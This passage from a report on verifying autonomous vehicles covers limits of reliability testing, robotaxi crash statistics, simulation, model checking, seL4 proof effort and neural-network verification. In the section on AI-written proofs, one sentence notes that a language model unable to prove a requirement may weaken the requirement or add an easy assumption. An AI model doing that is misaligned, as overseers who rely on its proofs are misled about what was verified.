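In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli consider a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so waiting for the first failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten units. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a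 second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so the vehicle has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. A thousand failure-free hours justify an even bet on the next thousand. Their formula also implies a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, the same figure as the rule above. To claim much more, the observer must already have believed in the system before the test. In one of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to start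 out believing in the million.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for claims about the next one. If a development method has produced $n$ sufficiently reliable systems out of $n$, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will succeed at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five successes out of five give 86%, which is encouraging for a project manager but far too low to support a claim about failures in a billion hours.

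Engineers also hope to extrapolate from how reliability improves as they find and fix faults. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests plotting such growth curves to estimate when a system will be good enough, though it warns that most models ignore changes in the environment. The curves work for modest goals. In test data from a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, so about 12 times the testing gave less than four times the reliability. Progress slows because the common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. Data from some large systems suggest that about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

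Butler and Finelli extrapolated the growth curve of an experimental program in which removing the first few bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

Writing the program several times and taking a majority vote of the outputs doesn't remove the problem either, because the versions may not fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard and tend to make every version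 fail. Testing can't rule out shared failures at the low rates that matter. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing has a 92% chance of showing no shared failure.

Measuring reliability is still worthwhile. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated.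 They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. A well-funded programme could demonstrate that the supply vehicle fails no more than once in 10,000 missions, but not that it fails no more than once in a billion.

### What driverless mileage has shown

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

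Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, estimated how much test driving it would take to show that an autonomous vehicle is as safe as New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 medallion cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that caused death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 401 million test miles without such a crash, and 123 million would give only 60% confidence. They call these distances optimistic because the calculation assumes that test driving is representative and that failures are independent.

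Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the distance in the RAND calculation. In September 2026, it published results for 271 million miles without a human driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company compared its injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance and found 841 fewer, an 82% reduction according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. Loupia adds that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

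An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, looked at about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
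|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo, crashes with injuries | 271 million | about 185 | about 1,026 | 82% |
| IIHS, crashes | about 50 million | about 64 | about 203 | 68% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If the human figures are exact, the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% in the first row and 60% to 76% in the second, allowing for random variation in Waymo's crash counts. The main uncertainty is the comparison with people. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, disputes the institute's conclusion, arguing that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. People leave many minor crashes unreported, so counting every crash for robotaxis but only reported ones for people would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing robotaxis on easy streets with people on all streets would make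 robotaxis look better than they are.

The mix of driving also affects these results. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result, so an average over several cities may be a poor guide to any one of them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Some of the reduction in injury crashes could therefore come from cars with nobody inside to injure, since a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Empty cars can't explain a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists, though.

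Deaths are harder to assess. At the rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would kill about three people in 271 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance of killing nobody. Waymo has also changed its software during those miles, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each new version. The mileage is strong evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they operate, but weak evidence about the supply vehicle, which has different software and drives on mud.

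### Sampling dangerous missions more often

Most test miles are uneventful and so reveal little. Simulation lets a team create dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If situation $x_i$ has probability $P(x_i)$ in real use and $Q(x_i)$ in the simulator, the estimated failure probability from $n$ drives is

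$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if drive $i$ ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. Because of this correction, the result estimates how often the vehicle would fail in service, which a deliberate search for failures can't do.

For example, a pedestrian might step out in fog on one mission in 10,000, and the vehicle might hit the pedestrian in 10% of those missions. The vehicle then fails once in 100,000 missions. Estimating this rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, or 9.6 million missions drawn from the real profile. If the simulator instead creates the foggy encounter in half of all drives, the encounter occurs 5,000 times as often as in the real profile, so each collision counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. About 1,800 drives then give the same precision as the 9.6 million missions.

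Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of drives needed to measure a known danger, but it doesn't reduce the number of ordinary missions needed to rule out an unknown one. The same 1,800 drives include only about 900 without the foggy encounter. If the vehicle also fails on one ordinary mission in 10,000, for a reason nobody suspects, there is a 91% chance that this failure won't occur in those 900 drives. The team would then report a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 11 times higher. By the $3/p$ rule, 900 failure-free ordinary drives show only that the vehicle fails on fewer than one ordinary mission in 300.

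Machine learning can choose which situations to sample. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated road users to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would be most informative, and removed uneventful driving from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. At those rates, the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

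The researchers could correct their results because they had a statistical model of how people normally drive. If such a model makes dangerous cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated number of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. The model is least certain about these events because, as Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain little information about them. An army planning supply runs across open country has far fewer recordings than a researcher studying motorways.

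### How far to trust a simulator

The Department of Defense guidebook says that simulation running faster than real time can examine an autonomous system over "trillions of scenarios". A trillion one-minute drives would take a million computers almost two years. Those drives could cover each of the supply vehicle's 16.8 million combinations about 60,000 times, but could not cover all 17.6 trillion of its combinations of conditions and histories even once. The guidebook also warns that some decision software runs properly only in real time. If a mission lasts eight hours and the simulator can't speed it up, a million computers would need more than 900 years to simulate a trillion missions.

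If all trillion simulated drives succeeded, the failure probability inside the simulator would be below about 3 in a trillion. The figure for the real vehicle could be far higher. Let $q$ be the probability that a real mission includes something that the simulator gets wrong in a way that matters, such as how wet clay grips a tyre. If the simulator gives the right result for all other missions, then

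$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + q$$

If $q$ could be as high as 1 in 1,000, no amount of simulation can support a claim that the vehicle fails on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000. The $3/p$ rule also applies to $q$. Showing that $q$ is below 1 in 10,000 using only random real missions would take 30,000 missions in which the simulator was right every time, as many as it would take to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 by testing the vehicle directly.

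Teams can check a simulator more thoroughly by comparing its measurements with real ones, as well as comparing passes and failures. A real stop that is 3 metres longer than the simulated one reveals an error in the tyre model even if both vehicles stop in time. The guidebook also recommends comparing the spread of results, since a simulator can get the average stopping distance right and still underestimate the worst cases. Engineers can cheaply check the models of tyres, cameras and radio links separately, but this leaves the interactions between them untested.

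The guidebook acknowledges that methods can cover huge numbers of situations only by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. It recommends alternating between the two. Large batches of simulations identify the conditions where the outcome is uncertain, and a few realistic tests check those conditions. If the results don't match, the simulator's models or assumptions are usually wrong, so the team repairs the simulator and repeats the affected runs. This is a sensible way to find errors in a simulator, but the realistic tests can't be used on their own to estimate $q$ because they concentrate on selected conditions.

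Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 2011 article that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the oracle that judges each result. If the supply vehicle's oracle detects only half of all failures, 30,000 missions with no detected failures support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate, not 1 in 10,000. More such missions would lower the limit, but no number of missions would reveal a kind of failure that the oracle never detects.

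Cummings (2026), an engineering professor at George Mason University, takes a firmer position in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*. Cummings argues from experience with self-driving cars that real-world testing is essential for uncovering hidden kinds of failure, and that relying on simulation alone for AI in weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. The inequality above supports this, since nobody can learn the size of $q$ from the simulator itself.

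### Related missions and changed conditions

The $3/p$ rule assumes independent missions. If the team runs its 30,000 missions on 100 routes, 300 times each, and the route alone determines whether the vehicle fails, it has made only 100 independent trials. Those support a limit of about 3 in 100, which is 300 times weaker than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent missions would support. In practice, weather and traffic vary on each route, so the limit will lie between these two figures. Running all the missions in one dry summer, or in a simulator that reuses the same few landscapes, similarly reduces the effective number of independent trials.

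The rule also assumes that the profile stays the same. If one test mission in 1,000 involves ice and the vehicle fails on 2% of icy missions, a trial of 30,000 missions will include about 30 with ice and have a 55% chance of showing no failures on them. If the army then sends the vehicle to a region where one mission in ten involves ice, ice alone will cause failures on one mission in 500, which is 20 times the limit that the trial seemed to support.

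Littlewood and Strigini warn in their 1993 paper that reliability always belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The team can set a limit on the damage, however. If no situation becomes more than $k$ times as likely as it was in the trial, the failure probability can rise at most $k$-fold:

$$p_{\text{new}} \le k\,p_{\text{old}}$$

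In the example, ice becomes 100 times as likely, so a trial that supported 1 in 10,000 now supports only 1 in 100. The inequality is useful for modest changes, such as 50% more night driving, but not for a situation that never occurred in the trial's profile.

Military missions often change this much. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. Its examples for autonomous systems include a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS but is sent to a war where GPS is unavailable, and a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads that has to drive on the left in Britain. Human crews adapt to such changes and may notice when they can't, but a failure rate measured for the old mission gives little reason to expect an autonomous vehicle to do either.

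### An enemy who chooses the situations

An enemy, unlike the weather, can look for the supply vehicle's weaknesses. A fleet of 100 would meet the vehicle's one fatal combination among 16.8 million by chance about once in 460 years. An enemy who discovers that combination and can recreate it on one mission in ten will destroy about ten vehicles a day. This makes the combination 1.7 million times as likely, so multiplying the trial's limit of 1 in 10,000 by $k$ gives a number above 1, which is useless as a limit on the failure rate.

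Road users can be careless or malicious, but most try to avoid a crash and often make up for a robotaxi's mistakes. Weapons have to work even when an enemy is trying to make them fail. The enemy may watch how they behave, or capture one and test it for as long as it likes. Every vehicle in the fleet runs the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them, whereas human drivers vary and warn one another. The failures can also be worse than a lost delivery, because an enemy might trick an armed system into firing on civilians or its own side.

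Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the enemy tends to require sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against a system's own faults. A lower requirement makes random failures easier to test for, but it doesn't address failures caused by an enemy.

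Testers can hire people to play the enemy, and the guidebook recommends such adversarial testing. If attackers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the $3/p$ rule puts the success rate of such attempts below 1%. But real enemies may be more skilled, and they learn from each attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. The guidebook also says that some threats are hard to simulate fully, and enemy tactics change after the trial. If an enemy can bring about any situation it chooses, the army would need to know that none of those situations is fatal. That is a claim about every such state, so the $3N$ calculation applies again, and a proof that covers many states at once becomes much more attractive than a sample.

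## Proving that a system meets its specification

A model checker is a program that proves properties of a system by checking every state the system can reach. An engineer gives it a model, which lists the system's variables and the rules for changing them, and a description of the states that must never occur.

Suppose two supply vehicles, A and B, share a bridge that can carry only one of them. Each vehicle is away from the bridge, cleared to cross, or on the bridge, so the pair has nine states. A vehicle may clear itself if the other isn't on the bridge, and it drives on some time later. The forbidden state has both vehicles on the bridge. The model checker starts with both vehicles away and keeps adding the states that one more move can lead to:

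| Moves | New states |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Both away |
| 1 | A cleared and B away; A away and B cleared |
| 2 | Both cleared; A on the bridge and B away; A away and B on the bridge |
| 3 | A on the bridge and B cleared; A cleared and B on the bridge |
| 4 | Both on the bridge |

The checker then reports the path to the forbidden state: A clears itself, B clears itself, A drives on, B drives on. A test team could run the vehicles for months without both clearing themselves at nearly the same moment. If the engineer changes the rule so that a vehicle may clear itself only when the other is away, the vehicles can reach only five states, and none is forbidden. The checker stops when every move leads to a state it has already checked. That amounts to a proof for journeys of any length, because every move leaves the vehicles in one of those five states.

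### How the cost grows

A checker that lists states visits each reachable state once and follows each move out of it, so its work is proportional to the number of states and moves. Under the faulty rule, $k$ vehicles can reach all $3^k$ states. Twenty vehicles have 3.5 billion states, which take about an hour to check at a million states a second. Thirty vehicles have 206 trillion, which take six and a half years at the same rate, and storing the list at two bits per vehicle takes 1.5 petabytes.

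Under the corrected rule, 20 vehicles can reach only 41 states, because at most one of them is ever cleared or on the bridge. The number of states grows exponentially again if each vehicle stores information that doesn't depend on the others. For example, if each vehicle also records whether it has delivered its load, the 41 states become 43 million.

Exponential growth is probably a problem for every model-checking procedure, not only this one. A model with $n$ yes-or-no variables can fit on a page and still have $2^n$ states. Complexity theorists have proved that deciding whether such a model can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This is because a computer with $n$ bits of memory is itself a model with $n$ yes-or-no variables, and its program is the list of rules.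 To find out whether the program will ever answer "yes", one can make that answer the forbidden state and run the model checker. A checker that was fast on every model could therefore solve all those problems quickly, which complexity theorists believe is impossible.

Clarke writes in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but that engineers can now verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. Both can be true because the worst-case theorem implies only that every checker is slow on some models. The models in its proof imitate arbitrary computer programs, whereas engineers mostly build systems from repeated parts with limited connections, partly so that they can understand them. Faster methods exploit that structure.

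### Ways around the explosion

A checker can avoid listing every state by storing descriptions of sets of states. The phrase "vehicle A is away" describes a third of the $3^k$ states, and it stays the same length however many vehicles there are. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking*, stored such descriptions as binary decision diagrams. These are flow charts that test one variable at a time and end in "yes" or "no", with identical parts merged. The checker applies the rules to the whole diagram, so one operation turns the set of states reachable in three moves into the set reachable in four. It stops when the diagram no longer changes.

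The journal version of *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) reports verifying models with more than $10^{20}$ states, when methods that list states one by one had reached about $10^8$. Listing $10^{20}$ states at a billion a second would take over 3,000 years. Later refinements raised the number of states past $10^{120}$.

Symbolic checking fails when the diagram becomes too large, and the diagram's size can depend on the order in which it tests the variables. Take $n$ pairs of yes-or-no variables, and the set of states in which both members of at least one pair are "yes". A diagram that tests one pair after another has $2n+2$ nodes. A diagram that tests the first member of every pair before any second member has to keep track of all the earlier results, and has $2^{n+1}$ nodes. For 20 pairs, the first order gives 42 nodes and the second gives about 2.1 million.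 Software can search for a good order, but some calculations have none. The diagram for multiplying two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order, and a vehicle multiplies whenever it calculates how far it will travel during its reaction time.

Another method saves work when the order of events doesn't matter. Ten vehicles can start their engines in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. A checker that follows a single order visits only 11. Burch and colleagues state the condition that doing $x$ and then $y$ must have the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$. Vehicles clearing themselves for the bridge don't meet this condition under the corrected rule, because the first one to do so blocks the other. The method also doesn't help with circuits whose parts all change together at each clock tick, since there are no alternative orders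 to skip.

Engineers who mainly want to find faults can limit the number of moves they search. A bounded model checker writes out $m$ moves as one logical formula, which can be true only if the system can reach a forbidden state within those moves. A program called a solver then looks for yes-or-no values that make the formula true. For the faulty bridge rule, the solver finds no collision within three moves but finds one within four. The solver may need exponential time in the worst case, but modern solvers identify why an attempt failed and use that to rule out many others.

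An engineer who stopped the search at three moves would have passed a faulty rule. The search is a proof only if $m$ is large enough to reach every reachable state, and that number can be exponential in the number of bits of state. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 4.3 billion moves, or about 50 days, so a search of 1,000 moves would never reach a fault that the overflow causes.

The last method is to start with a model that has too little detail and add more only where the proof needs it. Suppose the supply vehicle must never enter water deeper than 50 centimetres, and its depth sensor has 65,536 possible readings. The checker begins with a model that ignores the sensor, and finds a path on which the vehicle drives into deep water. When it tries that path on the full model, the route planner keeps the vehicle out of the water, so the alarm was false. The checker then adds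 one yes-or-no variable for whether the reading is above 50 centimetres, and the new model passes. The simplified model allows everything that the full model allows, so the proof also holds for the full model.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement works when a few facts determine whether the requirement holds. It fails when the answer depends on the exact values of many variables, such as the fuel left after a long series of detours. The method then adds detail to its simplified model after each false alarm until that model is as large as the original. For a program with infinitely many states, the process may never end.

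### Proofs about program code

Engineers can also state a property and write the proof themselves in an interactive theorem prover such as Isabelle, which accepts only steps that follow logically. One argument can cover every value of a variable, just as a geometry proof can cover every triangle, so the length of the proof doesn't depend on the number of states.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof shows that this code always behaves as specified, assuming the assembly, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly. It is 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and a good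 deal of new research.

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), the operating-systems blogger microkerneldude objects to how people quote these figures. Software generated some of the 200,000 lines, and people wrote 165,000. Of the 20 person-years usually quoted for the proof, 11 went into seL4 itself and most of the rest went into reusable tools and libraries.

Eleven person-years for 7,500 lines is about three lines a day, assuming 220 working days a year. Aviation software certified at the strictest safety level, mainly through reviews and tests, is produced at 3 to 12 lines a day. The seL4 team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, or nearly six lines a day. For a small program, a complete proof therefore takes roughly as much work as the most demanding conventional certification.

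Larger programs are a different matter. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 proved statements from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them. They found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Their earlier work had found that effort is proportional to the length of the proof. Together, the two results imply

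$$\text{effort} \propto (\text{length of statement})^2$$

so doubling the statement multiplies the effort by four. This is a power law with an exponent of 2, much steeper than the 1.1 in COCOMO II but still far from exponential. It is also better evidence than the aircraft figures, because the researchers measured real proofs instead of running a cost model. But nearly all the data come from one prover, and the square law describes individual statements, so applying it to whole systems is an extrapolation.

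Much of the work on seL4 went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150. If a kernel has 10 operations and 10 invariants, there are 100 combinations to check, and doubling both numbers raises that to 400. microkerneldude explains the square law in a similar way, saying that the effort depends on how much of the state can affect a piece of code and how much other code can change that state.

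The post lists six verified systems, two of them under the placeholder names XXX and YYY. If the same square law applied to all six, the last column of this table would have the same value in every row.

| System | Who finds the proof steps | Code, thousand lines | Specification, thousand lines | Proof, thousand lines | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| seL4 | People | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 6.9 |
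| CertiKOS | People | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |
| SeKVM | People | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Mostly software | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 2.7 |
| YYY | Mostly software | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.1 |
| XXX | Mostly software | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 14 |

seL4 and SeKVM fit the same curve fairly well, as do Ironclad and YYY, whose proofs are about a third as long for a given specification. CertiKOS doesn't fit at all. microkerneldude suspects that XXX is too small for the square law to apply, since any project has some fixed costs. Six systems can't establish a law, but they do show why the popular ratio of proof to code is misleading. CertiKOS has nearly as much code as Ironclad, less than half as much specification, and almost three times as much proof.

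The supply vehicle has a million lines of code, 133 times as many as the verified part of seL4. If the effort per line stayed constant, proving them correct would take about 1,500 person-years. If the specification grew in proportion to the code and the square law applied to the whole system, it would take about 196,000 person-years. Even quadratic growth can make a full proof impractical, so engineers try to divide the proof among modules or verify only a small monitor.

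### Neural networks

A proof about the vehicle's program doesn't cover the neural network that processes its camera images, because that network's behaviour depends on learned weights. Once a verifier assumes which neurons are on (have positive input), the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard algorithms can quickly check whether any input in a given range breaks the requirement. However, a network with $k$ neurons has up to $2^k$ on-off patterns to check.

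Guy Katz and colleagues (not the Katz of the taxiing study) proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, so that finding an input that breaks the requirement is the same as solving the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have tried and failed to do for decades.

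As with model checking, trained networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Suppose a neuron receives $2x-3$. If $x$ is between 2 and 5, the input ranges from 1 to 7, so the neuron is always on and the verifier needs to consider only that case. If $x$ can be anything from 0 to 5, the input ranges from −3 to 7, and the verifier may have to consider both on and off. If 280 of a network's 300 neurons are settled this way, at most $2^{20}$ on/off patterns remain, or about a million, instead of $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers calculate these ranges through the whole network, split one unsettled neuron at a time into its two cases, and drop a branch as soon as its range satisfies the requirement.

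A wider range of inputs leaves more neurons unsettled, so proofs about small changes to one input are much easier than proofs about every input. The difficulty also depends on how the network is built. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool that rewrites a network to have more unsettled neurons while computing exactly the same outputs, which makes the same requirement harder to prove.

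The 2026 competition set 3,373 problems in its main track. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The time limits averaged a little over two minutes. The problems included these:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice |
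| Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simple formula |
| Labels small images, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Labels photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after slight changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons. When Guy Katz and colleagues first tried to verify its requirements, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof. The taxiing problem uses the combined network from the runway-image study.

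The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformer problems use networks cut to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, although these networks are far smaller than the photograph classifier. For another set of problems, Kaulen tested six image classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems. Widening one network raised its share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%, but widening another left its share at 1.3%.

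The 94% score covers problems that the participants chose by vote, many with very narrow requirements, so it doesn't mean that engineers can verify 94% of the networks they use. The traffic-sign problems check three images per network. One set of indoor-robot problems covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, while the robot-arm evaluations described earlier found failures when the camera moved visibly. Even for small changes, a proof is often impossible because the network doesn't meet the requirement. One of Kaulen's classifiers labelled 84% of ordinary images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and stayed right under such changes for only 66%.

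Verifiers also have bugs. In a competition between verifiers, the organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one unfinished program, 94 from the program that came fourth, and one from the winner. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they find these errors when one verifier produces an input that violates a requirement another claimed to have proved. One long-term aim is for each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, as theorem provers already do.

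### Proofs and verifiers written by AI

Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, is largely the work of AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which grew out of a long series of research papers, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378, though it ran without a graphics processor. Vibecheck relies mostly on published techniques, so the two months don't include the research behind them. Still, its result suggests that building a good verifier now takes far less labour than it did.

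AI can write proofs for ordinary software. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to spell out more of the argument. On a separate test of proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. But the tasks are mostly short programs, so the success rates don't show how many person-years AI would save on a system like seL4.

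The seL4 records give an upper limit on the labour that AI-written proofs could save. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, writing its formal specifications took about half a person-year, and the proofs took 11. If AI had written every line of proof without help, the total would have fallen from 13.7 person-years to 2.7, a saving of 80%. In April 2025, microkerneldude saw almost no chance that anyone would soon verify a system as complex as seL4 with automatic solvers. That forecast doesn't cover language models that write proofs for interactive provers, the work that took people 11 person-years on seL4.

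AI is well suited to writing proofs because a theorem prover rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the model or read the whole proof. But the prover will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If a model can't prove a requirement, it may weaken the requirement or add an assumption that makes the proof easy. So somebody has to read the specification and the assumptions. For the seL4 microkernel, the specification is 4,900 lines, about 3% as long as the 165,000-line proof.

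### What a proof leaves out

Writing a correct specification is hard even for simple tasks. microkerneldude gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output has the right length and is in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on will satisfy it. If the specification also requires every number in the output to appear in the input, the program can still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also say that each number appears equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof longer, even though the program stays the same.

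Nobody has a comparable definition for the decisions that make a vehicle autonomous. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable", but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements. Even their simple example, a rule to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian the system sees, covers perception, decision and braking, which engineers describe in different terms. An engineer might prove that the planner orders a stop whenever the camera software reports a pedestrian, and that the brakes then stop the vehicle in time. But proving that the camera software reports every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of an image with a pedestrian in it.

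Many of the competition's requirements avoid this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled and requiring the network to give the same label when the image changes slightly. The proof applies only to images very close to the original. The collision-avoidance network is easier to specify because its five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write rules about aircraft instead of pixels.

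A proof also depends on a model of the surroundings. To prove that the supply vehicle stops within 20 metres, an engineer has to assume something about how well its tyres grip. Assuming a dry road makes the proof easy but leaves out rain, while allowing any surface, including ice, makes the requirement false at any useful speed. The engineer has to choose something in between, and the proof can't show whether that choice matches the roads where the vehicle will drive. Leahy and colleagues note that designers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

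The team needs random real missions to find out how often an assumption is false, as it does with errors in a simulator, and the proof can't rule out failure on those missions. The proof is more useful against an enemy because it rules out every fatal combination within the model, so the enemy has to make an assumption false, perhaps by smearing mud over the depth sensor.

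## Designing a system so that less needs verifying

Engineers can also change the vehicle, or the job it does, so that there is less to test or prove. The table shows how two such changes, separately and together, would reduce the supply vehicle's combinations and the time needed to simulate them at one minute per drive.

| Design | Combinations | Time on one computer |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 12 factors together | $4^{12}$ = 16,777,216 | 32 years |
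| 3 factors fixed | $4^9$ = 262,144 | 6 months |
| Two separate modules with 6 factors each | $2 \times 4^6$ = 8,192 | 6 days |
| 3 factors fixed, the rest split into modules of 5 and 4 | $4^5 + 4^4$ = 1,280 | 21 hours |

### Restricting the operating conditions

The army might fix three factors by letting the vehicle drive only in daylight, without rain, and on roads closed to other traffic. Each fixed factor divides the number of combinations by four, so fixing three divides it by 64. A looser rule that allows two settings for each of these three factors leaves about 2.1 million combinations.

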